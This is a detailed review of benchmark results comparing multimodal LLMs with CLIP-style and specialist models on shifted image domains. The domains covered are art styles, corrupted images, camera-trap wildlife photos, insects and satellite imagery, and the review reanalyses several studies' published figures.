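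DomainNet is a harder test because models must choose among 345 labels. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4V and Gemini scored well above the best specialist, which had trained on the collection's other styles, and LLaVA scored well below it. Gemini left 189 of the 1,800 queries unanswered and GPT-4V left 90. If these count as errors, Gemini drops to 67.4% and GPT-4V to 64.6%, still ahead of CLIP. But the scores are less certain than a sample of 1,800 images would suggest. In a smaller sample of 180 images, GPT-4V scored 83.3% and Gemini 91.0%, about 15 points above their scores in the larger sample before that adjustment, while CLIP's score hardly changed. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap.

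The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, scored 76.7% on DomainNet, ahead of Claude 3 and Qwen2-VL and about 4 points behind Gemini 1.5. It also scored higher than GPT-4V (74.8%) and Gemini (75.3%) did in the 2024 version of Han and colleagues' study. Encoder size does not explain all of the rise from the smaller CLIP's 58.2%, because LLaVA and GPT-4V also scored 11 and 7 points higher in this study than in Han and colleagues'. But Gemini Pro Vision scored almost the same in both studies, so its 17-point lead over the smaller CLIP seems to depend largely on the choice of a small encoder. On Office-Home, Gemini 1.5 scored 7 points higher than the larger CLIP, and GPT-4 scored less than 2 points higher.

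Some older open MLLMs did very badly when the label list was long. CogVLM scored 98.3% on PACS but 8.1% on DomainNet, and MiniGPT-4 scored 94.5% and 0.0%. Random guessing would score 0.3% on DomainNet, so MiniGPT-4's zero suggests that it did not answer in the required form, and is little evidence of whether it recognised the objects.

### Sketches and corrupted photographs of ImageNet's classes

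*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov et al., 2025) compared newer MLLMs with a still larger contrastive encoder, OpenCLIP H, on several variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them. ImageNet-C contains photographs with common corruptions such as blur and pixelation. The comparison also included a specialist model, Model Soups, which was trained on ImageNet.

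| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9 | 95.5 | 74.2 | – |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 93.8 | 73.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 84.4 | 67.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 70.4 | 57.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 55.5 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 49.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 34.5 |

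OpenCLIP H beat every MLLM on all four datasets. The MLLMs were already behind on ordinary photographs, and the change to sketches did not widen the gap. GPT-4o and OpenCLIP H both kept 87% of their ImageNet accuracy on sketches. Corruption affected the models more unevenly. GPT-4o kept 81% and OpenCLIP H kept 79%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept only 65%.

Some MLLMs may have been less accurate because each request contained several images to save money. Ramachandran and colleagues saw no significant loss from this in general, but the reasoning model o4-mini did better with smaller batches, so its 55.9% on ImageNet is probably too low. GPT-4o seems unaffected, since its 77.2% is close to the 76.4% that Kisel and colleagues measured with a closed list. Errors in ImageNet's labels may account for part of GPT-4o's 7-point deficit, since correcting them raised its accuracy more than SigLIP's.

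The comparison does not include ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles, or ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because most classifiers mislabel them. Its newest models date from early 2025. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues still used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 because problems with OpenAI's interface made GPT-5 hard to evaluate reliably.

Whether MLLMs or contrastive encoders classify art more accurately can depend on the collection, even when the task is the same. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) compares them on classifying Christian art by subject. On one dataset, the MLLMs scored between 82% and 90% and beat the contrastive models. On another, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 56.8% and GPT-4o scored 45.8%.

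### Adding noise and changing the style

Han and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed when they altered images from PACS, VLCS and Office-Home.

Random noise made little difference. On PACS and VLCS, the accuracy of all four models changed by less than 1 point. On Office-Home, CLIP lost about 4 points, LLaVA 2, GPT-4V 1.5 and Gemini almost nothing. A simple explanation for the high scores on noisy PACS images is that the noise was mild. Han and colleagues instead take the scores as a hint that these images were in the models' training data, but they had only just made the images.

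Restyling with ControlNet had a larger effect on Office-Home:

| Model | Original | Restyled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 72.2 | −5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 70.3 | 61.8 | −8.5 |
| GPT-4V | 88.9 | 75.5 | −13.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 92.2 | 79.4 | −12.8 |

Under such changes, GPT-4V stayed ahead of CLIP, but its lead shrank from 11 points to 3, and it answered only 1,238 of the 1,800 queries about restyled images. Han and colleagues describe GPT-4V as exceptionally stable, but the small CLIP model was the most stable of the four.

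On VLCS, restyling raised accuracy instead, from 80.8% to 92.4% for CLIP and from 80.9% to 93.2% for GPT-4V. The generator may have produced cleaner pictures in which the labelled object stands out, and even newly generated images can be typical of the training data.

### Have the models seen the test images before?

All the public collections above are old enough to be in the training data of recent MLLMs. This could inflate the scores, because a model may have memorised the test images and their labels or learned from many other images of the same kind.

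Ramachandran and colleagues checked for memorisation using images that appeared online after the models were released. The MLLMs also did well on these, and the researchers found no evidence that contamination had distorted their results. This check cannot rule out the second possibility, because a new photograph of a dog looks much like millions of older ones.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem is models' familiarity with the type of image. They searched the public dataset LAION-400M and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts as ImageNet-C. They also cite research that found overlap between LAION-400M and datasets defined by artistic style. Models trained on web data have therefore already been trained on such images.

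### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C by applying six distortions, each at five strengths, to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", which makes about 131,000 images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified a subset of 48,000. The prompt listed the 16 classes and gave a few examples of each in words. Random guessing would score 6.3%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

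| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best vision model (EVA-G) | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 42.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent lines in the local colour replace the image | 45.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 65.1 | 46.2 | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
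| Luminance checkerboard | Squares of a grid become lighter and darker in turn | 80.1 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover it | 54.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it | 36.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| **All six** | | **54.1** | **50.2** | **67.5** | **55.2** | **47.0** |

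Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that LAION-C images are further from web data than ImageNet-C images are. The first is that vision models classify LAION-C less accurately, though difficulty alone is weak evidence. The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features an encoder computes from two sets of images. The distance to LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

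To check that the distortions had not destroyed too much information, Li and colleagues trained one of the vision models on images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contain usable clues.

At the highest distortion strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that successful models use clues from what remains of the background. This would help explain why models beat people on the distortions that cover the object, while people do better on mosaics and glitched images.

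The human scores come from 19 students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. They might have done better with more time. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" score combines results from several people. GPT-4o scored about the same as this combined best and 7 points higher than the average participant.

EVA-G scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o, but it had specialist training. All the conventional vision models in the study were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and Li and colleagues formed their 16 broad classes from ImageNet's classes. Two of these models began as CLIP encoders and scored 57% to 58% after this extra training, only a few points more than GPT-4o scored without it. The study did not test zero-shot CLIP, so it does not show whether a contrastive encoder would beat an MLLM on equal terms. A ResNet-50,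 an older type of network trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%.

The scores for single distortions deserve some caution. For the model that received extra training, one table gives an initial accuracy of 64.4% on geometric shapes, but the results by distortion strength in another table average 12%.

When the MLLMs had to explain their answers, they often described things that were not there. For example, Gemini mistook a tool in a mildly glitched picture for a musical instrument and mentioned a drumstick. On images with stickers, both MLLMs tended to name what was in the small patches and miss the larger picture behind them.

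### OODBench: objects that are not the main subject

For OODBench, Lin and colleagues took everyday photographs from the collections COCO and LVIS, and street scenes from the driving datasets nuScenes and Cityscapes. The scoring models were CLIP and BLIP-2, which also learned to match images with text. Let *S*(*x*, *c*) be the score of category *c* for image *x*. A scoring model flags an object if

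$$S(x,c)<0.05\quad\text{or}\quad S(x,c)<\max_{c'\neq c}S(x,c')$$

Both models must flag an object for it to enter the hard set, but only one needs to for the easier set. The ordinary set, used for comparison, contains image-category pairs that the procedure did not flag. The second condition is very broad because only one category can have the highest score. In a picture of a bus, a cyclist and a traffic light, each scoring model therefore flags at least two of the three, however clearly they are visible.

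For each object, the MLLM answers one question about whether the image contains it and another about whether the image does not contain it. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Model | Image encoder | Ordinary set | Easier set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not public | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | not public | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
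| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | ViT-H/14 | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | its own | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | CLIP-L/14 | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | CLIP-L/14 | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL (7B) | SigLIP-L and SAM-B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | InternViT | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

GPT-4o thus lost 27 points between the ordinary and the hard set. Part of the problem is the negative question. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" follows from the precision *P* and the recall *R*:

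$$1-\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}=1-\frac{0.710\times0.365}{0.635}\approx0.59$$

GPT-4o found 71% of the hard objects when asked whether they were present, but was right only 59% of the time when asked whether they were absent. Some of the extra errors probably come from the negative wording of the question rather than from the image.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary set from 92.0% to 78.1%.

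There is no sign that this selection is strongly biased against CLIP-based models in particular. If it mainly exploited weaknesses of CLIP, the MLLMs with a CLIP encoder should lose the most, but LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL lost 22 and 24 points, while InternVL2.5, with a different encoder, lost 33. The comparison is not conclusive, because it covers only eight models, which also differ in many other ways.

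Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on COCO with two other scoring models, GroupViT and LiT. GPT-4o's accuracy on the selected objects rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, Qwen2-VL's rose from 78.7% to 80.2%, and Gemini's stayed at 67.0%. The choice of scoring model therefore matters little. But GroupViT and LiT also learned by matching images with text, so this experiment cannot detect a bias that all models trained this way share.

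The number of scoring models had a clearer effect. Most MLLMs scored lowest on objects selected by two models, and higher with one, three or four. Lin and colleagues chose two because they considered this selection closest to what is truly out of distribution for MLLMs. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how they designed the benchmark.

The models had seen many similar photographs in training, but the accompanying texts rarely mentioned objects like the flagged ones. Lin and colleagues examined 50 open MLLMs, all trained on images from COCO. They applied the same selection method to COCO's training images and looked for the flagged objects in the accompanying texts. For 49 of the 50 models, they found with 95% confidence that the texts mentioned at most 5% of the flagged objects. The low scores on OODBench are therefore evidence that MLLMs miss minor objects in ordinary scenes,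 but little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar styles or distortions.

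## Can MLLMs identify animals in camera-trap pictures?

MLLMs identify animals in camera-trap pictures far more often than chance, but their accuracy drops sharply when many species are possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right animal in 76% of pictures when choosing from nine common African species. With a list of 96 species, the best of four small open MLLMs was right about a third of the time. BioCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on images of living things, was right on 71% of such pictures.

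### Why these pictures are difficult

Nobody aims or focuses a camera trap, so the animal can be blurred, distant or half outside the frame. At night, many cameras take black-and-white infrared pictures, so colour can't help identify the animal. *Advancing Biodiversity Monitoring by Integrating Multimodal AI Models into Camera Trap Workflow* (Alencar, Cunha and dos Santos, 2026) includes a picture from the Serengeti with an animal so faint that a box marks it for the reader. Of the models tested, only Gemini classified the picture as containing an animal. About 76% of the pictures in Snapshot Serengeti, the collection used in the paper, contain no animal.

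The background is a further problem for specialists. A camera takes thousands of pictures of the same scene, so a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with deer and then fail on pictures from another camera. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the WILDS version of iWildCam tests for this with a training set of 129,809 images from 243 cameras and a main test set of 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. *WILDS ICML*, a set of slides on the benchmark, reports that a trained network's macro F1 was 47.0% on new pictures from familiar cameras and 31.0% on pictures from new cameras.

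Some of the labels are also wrong. Annotators labeled each burst of pictures as a whole, so a frame can be labeled with an animal that had already left. No classifier can be expected to reach 100% accuracy on such data.

### Terra Incognita: ten classes

The table gives accuracy in percent on Terra Incognita from the two broad studies. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Han and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 |
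|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16, then ViT-L/14) | 21.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 48.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4V, then GPT-4 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, then Gemini 1.5 | 51.9 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | – | – | 58.5 |
| Claude 3 | – | – | 51.9 |
| Best listed specialist | 52.9 | – | 69.6 |

In both studies, Gemini, which had no training on the dataset, scored within about a point of the best specialist listed. But the same versions of LLaVA, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision each scored 15 to 18 points higher in the 2024 study than in the other. Both studies used ten classes, so the choice of images is the most likely cause. Han and colleagues drew images from every class, and a sample with more of the common, easily recognised animals would give higher scores.

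CLIP's scores in the table are probably too low to represent contrastive encoders fairly. *CATALOG* (2024) tested CLIP ViT-B/16, the same size that Han and colleagues used, on the dataset's two standard test sets. The model scored 39.1% on Cis-Test, which comes from the same cameras as the training images, and 34.7% on Trans-Test, which comes from other cameras. Long-CLIP, a variant that accepts longer texts, reached 42.4% and 37.6% in *WildIng* (2026). GPT-4V's lead over CLIP may therefore be closer to 10 points than to the 25 in the first column. Zero-shot CLIP had not been trained on images from either set of cameras, so the gap between its two scores suggests that the Trans-Test pictures are inherently harder.

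Specialist models can score higher than 53% or 70% on this kind of picture. *CATALOG* added a small trainable network to CLIP's image encoder, trained it on Terra Incognita, and reached 77.6% on Cis-Test and 71.9% on Trans-Test. Another approach is to find the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copy its label. Alencar and colleagues cite Vyskočil and Picek (2024), who did this with an image encoder called DINOv2 and reached 83.2% on CCT20, a set of American camera-trap pictures.

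These methods need labelled pictures of the animals they have to identify. Specialist models trained on another continent's animals do much worse. CATALOG scored 90.6% on Snapshot Serengeti after training on that dataset, but only 48.6% and 41.9% on the two Terra Incognita test sets, which is no better than the MLLMs in the table. Such training can even lower accuracy. In *WildIng*, CLIP was given an adapter, a small set of extra layers trained on other camera-trap pictures, and scored 27.5% on Cis-Test, 12 points below CLIP without the adapter. A biologist with no labelled pictures from the study area might therefore do as well with an MLLM as with a specialist model trained elsewhere.

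### Have MLLMs beaten the best trained models on iWildCam?

Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 and Gemini surpass the previous best methods on iWildCam. In their 2025 table, Gemini 1.5 has an accuracy of 74.8% and the previous best method has 34.3%, an apparent lead of about 40 points.

However, the 34.3% is exactly what Gemini Pro Vision scored in the study by Han and colleagues, not the score of a trained model. The table cites the paper that introduced LLaVA as its source. Specialist models had done far better. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds*, a list of published results, gives 71.6% for a network trained in the standard way and 74.5% for the best entry, COSMO, which adds information from a knowledge graph. If the tests were equally hard, Gemini 1.5 is 0.3 points ahead of the best listed specialist.

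They probably were not. The specialists had to choose among 182 species, whereas Gemini probably chose from only 11 labels. A third set-up, with just two species, fits the pattern of higher scores with shorter lists:

| Set-up | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, probably the full species list | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, probably 11 labels | 52.3 | 68.2 |
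| Zhang and colleagues, two species | 63.4 | 92.5 |

We could instead compare the specialists with the first row, where the list was probably long, but this may be unfair to Gemini. Its accuracy there is 34.3%, less than half of the standard network's 71.6%. However, the WILDS test set keeps the natural mix of pictures, in which a few frequent classes dominate. The standard network does well on those classes, but its macro F1 is only 31.0%.

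If Han and colleagues drew about the same number of pictures from each class, their accuracy is an average over species, which is closer to macro F1 than to ordinary accuracy. Gemini Pro Vision would then be about level with the standard network. The published results are not enough to confirm this, because neither broad study reports macro F1 for the MLLMs.

Specialists have also improved since then. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP does poorly on iWildCam but improves substantially with fine-tuning. A larger fine-tuned CLIP model in *AutoFT* (2024) beat the previous best method by 6.0 points of macro F1 on new cameras. The claim that MLLMs surpassed the best trained models therefore has no good support. At most, Gemini Pro Vision matched a basic specialist when scores were averaged across species.

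### Nine species from the Serengeti

Alencar and colleagues ran a larger test, with about 10,100 pictures of nine common classes: hyena, zebra, giraffe, buffalo, gazelle, wildebeest, elephant, lion and bird. The classes were nearly the same size, so random guessing would score 11%. The comparison included BLIP, an older, smaller model that also answers in text. The researchers fine-tuned BLIP and CLIP on about 2,200 pictures per class from other camera sites. They call this "few-shot" learning, although it used about 20,000 labelled pictures and changed the models' weights.

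| Model | Labelled training pictures | Accuracy | Macro F1, published | Macro F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 75.9 | 68.6 | 76.2 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 20,000 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | none | 68.7 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| CLIP | none | 45.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 20,000 | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| BLIP | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the averages. When classes are the same size, average recall should match accuracy, but Gemini's published average is 68.4%. Its nine recall values add up to 6.84, which gives 76.0% when divided by nine and 68.4% when divided by ten. The scoring program apparently counted replies outside the list as a tenth species with a recall of zero. If it averaged the F1 scores the same way, Gemini was slightly ahead of the fine-tuned BLIP on both measures instead of 7 points behind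 on one.

BLIP's near-zero score without training is far below chance, so it probably reflects replies in the wrong form more than an inability to tell a giraffe from a lion. CLIP's accuracy fell after fine-tuning, which is unusual because others have reported gains on iWildCam. Alencar and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. We can't infer much about the limits of these models from either result.

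Gemini and GPT-4o did best on animals with a distinctive shape. Gemini found 88% of the giraffes and 83% of the elephants, but only 61% of the wildebeest. GPT-4o found 94% of the hyenas, 50% of the wildebeest and 40% of the birds. (One table gives 94% for birds as well, but the published average only works out with the 40% stated in the text.)

In practice, somebody first has to remove the empty pictures. Alencar and colleagues tested separately whether MLLMs could do this, using about 10,000 pictures, half of them empty. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 85.7% and Gemini 83.2%. GPT-4o recognised 95% of the empty pictures and 76% of those with animals, while Gemini recognised 71% of the empty pictures and 95% of those with animals.

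Suppose a biologist has 1,000 pictures, of which 760 are empty and 240 show animals, as is typical of the Serengeti. At these rates, GPT-4o would discard 57 of the animal pictures and leave 39 empty ones to look through. Gemini would discard 11 animal pictures and leave 219 empty ones. Gemini is the better choice if missing a rare animal is a serious problem, even though its accuracy is lower. The fine-tuned BLIP was more balanced, correctly classifying 91% of the empty pictures and 91% of the animal pictures.

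All these figures could be somewhat too high for new projects. Snapshot Serengeti has been public since 2015, and Alencar and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have seen its pictures in training.

An MLLM can also help identify species whose names it has not learned to connect with pictures. Fabian and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA models to describe the animal in a picture, then matched the description against a database of species descriptions. Alencar and colleagues report that the best version was 70.1% accurate on camera-trap pictures from the Magdalena region, over 25 percentage points more than simple uses of CLIP. The method needs no labelled pictures of the species, but it depends on a complete and accurate database.

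### Small MLLMs compared with BioCLIP

Camera traps are often in places without a reliable internet connection, where only a model small enough to run on site is useful. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four MLLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3-VL and one Gemma 3 model. They compared these models with BioCLIP, which has only 300 million parameters but was trained on TreeOfLife-10M, a curated collection of biological images.

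The "clean" test pictures were photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife, and the others came from six camera-trap collections. Every multiple-choice prompt listed all 96 candidate species, so the chance level was 1%. The main comparison used 200 clean pictures and 200 camera-trap pictures. The MLLMs received each picture in three forms: cropped to the animal, in full, and in full with a box around the animal. BioCLIP classified the camera-trap pictures only in cropped form.

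| Model | Clean | Camera trap | Loss in points (95% interval) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, cropped pictures | 89.0 | 71.0 | 18.0 (10.4 to 25.6) | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 (16.8 to 27.8) | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7 | 25.2 | 11.5 (6.3 to 16.7) | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 (11.2 to 21.5) | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5 | 18.2 | 12.3 (7.5 to 17.1) | 60% |

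The MLLM figures are averages over the three forms. On cropped pictures alone, Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 54.5% on clean pictures to 32.0% on camera-trap pictures, and BioCLIP's lead over it grew from 34.5 to 39 points. The MLLMs did slightly worse on cropped pictures than on full ones, perhaps because cropping removes clues from the surroundings.

A specialist can be far more accurate than an MLLM and still lose as many points on camera-trap pictures. BioCLIP's training taught it which details distinguish species, but it could not restore details that blur or darkness had removed, and BioCLIP had learned mostly from clearer pictures. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the picture quality and not from a particular weakness of general-purpose models. As evidence, they note that the drop was about as large when a model only had to get the genus or family right.

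The similar losses are weak evidence for this conclusion, however. Suppose a share *u* of the camera-trap pictures were illegible to every model and the rest were as easy as clean ones. Each model's accuracy would then fall from *a* to (1 − *u*)*a*, and the most accurate model would lose the most points. BioCLIP's results imply

$$u=1-\frac{0.710}{0.890}\approx 0.20$$

With a fifth of the pictures illegible, Qwen3-VL 8B's score on cropped pictures should have fallen from 54.5% to about 43%. It fell to 32.0%, which is 11 points lower than expected and slightly more than sampling error would normally explain. The field conditions seem to have hurt this MLLM more than BioCLIP, relative to how each performed on clean pictures.

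The overlapping intervals do not show that the losses were equal either. To compare two losses, we need an interval for the difference between them. If we treat the two estimates as independent, its half-width follows from the half-widths of the published intervals, 7.6 and 5.5 points:

$$(22.3-18.0)\pm\sqrt{7.6^2+5.5^2}\approx 4.3\pm 9.4$$

The true difference could therefore be anything from 5 points in the MLLM's favour to 14 points in BioCLIP's. The researchers write that they failed to detect a difference and did not prove equality. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the MLLM's interval is as wide as would be expected for 600 independent pictures, but there were only 200, each shown three times.

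Quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory, also makes BioCLIP's lead in accuracy hard to interpret. The MLLMs ran with 4-bit weights, as they would on a small device, but BioCLIP ran at its normal precision. Some of the MLLMs' errors may come from this compression, and the study did not test uncompressed versions.

The other factor is missing answers, which counted as errors. BioCLIP always picks a species from the list, but Qwen3-VL 2B gave no answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions about camera-trap pictures. Counting only the questions it answered would raise its accuracy from 22.8% to about 44%, which is more than the 8B model achieved. The unanswered pictures may have been harder, so 44% could be too high. But Qwen3-VL 8B left at most 3% of the questions unanswered, so missing answers explain very little of its 39-point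 deficit.

BioCLIP's advantage is thus large and mostly real, at least against small models. It was also faster, taking about 0.6 seconds per picture on a laptop's processor against an average of 30 seconds for Qwen3-VL 8B. The study did not include large commercial MLLMs, and Alencar and colleagues did not include BioCLIP, so we cannot tell from the two studies how Gemini or GPT would compare with BioCLIP on the same pictures. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) describes BioCLIP's successor, BioCLIP 2, which was trained on 214 million biological images.

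### Similar and rare species

The small MLLMs were often roughly right. Their accuracy rose from about 40% for the species to almost 80% for the order, a much broader group such as the carnivores. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues found two reasons for the worst errors. The models identified the mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time because they confused it with a close relative, and a sharper picture might help with this. They identified the aardvark correctly only 17.1% of the time, although it looks like no other animal on the list. Their wrong answers were scattered over unrelated species, which suggests that they had learned too little about what an aardvark looks like.

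*FishNet++* (2025), which tests open models on underwater life, also separates frequent species from rare ones. The models had to match each picture to one of 35,133 species descriptions. *FishNet++* reports that all of them performed poorly, but that the MLLM Qwen2.5-VL did best on frequent species and the contrastive encoder SigLIP did best on rare ones.

### Invented species and the answer "Unknown"

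Without a list, an MLLM can name a species that does not exist. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues asked the small MLLMs for a scientific name (a genus plus a species) and looked up the replies in GBIF, an international database of species names. Between 5.9% and 9.6% of the replies looked like scientific names but were invented. In the sample with the higher rate, 6.3% of the replies combined a real genus with a species name that does not exist in it, and 3.3% had an invented genus. Gemma 3 invented names three to eight times as often as the Qwen3-VL models, and larger Qwen3-VL models invented them less often than smaller ones.

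Invented names are easy to catch by looking them up. This check misses real names given to the wrong animal, and those errors were far more common. The researchers recommend giving the model a list of candidate species, which prevents most invented names but requires knowing in advance which species might appear.

One could also let the model answer "Unknown". *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on insects. Its benchmark, which is unrelated to the camera-trap dataset Terra Incognita, contains 200 clear photographs of 100 known species from iNaturalist and 237 pictures of 100 rare or possibly undescribed species from Central and South America. Few or no pictures of the second group can have been in the models' training data. Twelve MLLMs had to give the order, family, genus and species of each insect, and to answer "Unknown" wherever they were not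 sure.

| Model | Named any species, known insects | Rightly held back, novel insects | Order F1, known insects | Species F1, known insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0 | 67.9 | 88.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 58.7 | 88.8 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 31.5 | 80.2 | 100 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 87.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

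The second column shows how often a model avoided giving a more specific answer than the experts could. Claude 3 Opus has the highest score, but it never named a species for the known insects either. Two other models that almost never named a species, Grok 2 Vision and Llama 4 Maverick, have exactly the same score, 87.8%, so a program that always answered "Unknown" would probably score this too. OpenAI's o3 was better at telling the groups apart. It named a species for 31.5% of the known insects and was too specific on only about 20% of the novel ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 40% and 41%, so whether it named a species hardly depended on whether the insect was known.

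The first column counts any species name as a success, even a wrong one. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the known insects, but its F1 score for species was 0.0, so almost all of those names were wrong. "Unknown" would have been the better answer for nearly every insect in both groups. These photographs were sharp and showed the whole insect, so poor picture quality cannot explain the errors. An entomologist who read the models' explanations found that some cited body parts not visible in the picture, and others relied on an insect's general outline or pose.

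## Can MLLMs classify satellite and aerial images?

MLLMs can often distinguish broad types of scene in satellite and aerial images, but they are much worse at identifying what a particular building or plot of land is used for. On FMoW, a satellite image dataset with 62 categories of use, the best MLLM in the two broad studies classified 34% of the images correctly. An older specialist network reached 53% on images taken years after its training data ended, but only 32% on those from Africa.

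### The view from above

Most photographs on the web show things from the side, with the main subject large and near the middle. A satellite image shows a building's roof instead of its front, and it has no natural top or bottom. The objects that matter may be only a few pixels wide. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024) tests GPT-4V and four open models on satellite and aerial images, and several of its tasks involve counting. GPT-4V's counts of cars agreed moderately with the true numbers (an R² of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its counts of trees (0.20) and animals (0.08) hardly agreed.

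Scale varies far more in satellite and aerial images than in everyday photographs. In the same study's set of American landmarks, the median sports venue covers 0.024 square kilometres and the median nature reserve covers 16.9. If each fills an image with the same number of pixels, one pixel of the reserve covers about 700 times as much ground as one pixel of the venue.

Many satellites also measure light that people cannot see. For example, the European Sentinel-2 satellites record near-infrared light, which helps distinguish healthy plants from bare soil. An MLLM normally takes images with only red, green and blue channels, so this information is lost unless someone converts it into visible colors.

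The labels can be difficult too. BigEarthNet, a collection of Sentinel-2 images, has separate labels for "Non-irrigated arable land", "Permanently irrigated land" and farmland with significant areas of natural vegetation. One image can show all three, and a single picture of a field may not show whether it is irrigated. FMoW's labels describe purpose, which is often invisible from above. For example, FMoW has separate labels for an airport, an airport hangar and an airport terminal.

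### FMoW: 62 kinds of land use

The table gives accuracy in percent from the two broad studies, using the 2025 figures for Zhang and colleagues. Random guessing would score 1.6%.

| Model | Han and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16, then ViT-L/14) | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4V, then GPT-4 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, then Gemini 1.5 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
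| Qwen2-VL | – | 34.0 |
| Claude 3 | – | 11.6 |

The two studies' results are much closer here than on camera-trap pictures. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* reports a third accuracy for GPT-4V, 19%, which is somewhat lower but supports the same conclusion.

The MLLMs' advantage over CLIP depends on which models we compare. GPT-4V was 8 points ahead of the small CLIP model, but GPT-4 was only 2 points ahead of the larger one. Qwen2-VL beat the larger CLIP model by 13 points. LLaVA was 6 points behind that CLIP model, even though LLaVA's image encoder is also a CLIP model. Nine older open MLLMs in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored between 1.3% and 6.2%, perhaps partly because, as on DomainNet, they did not answer in the required form.

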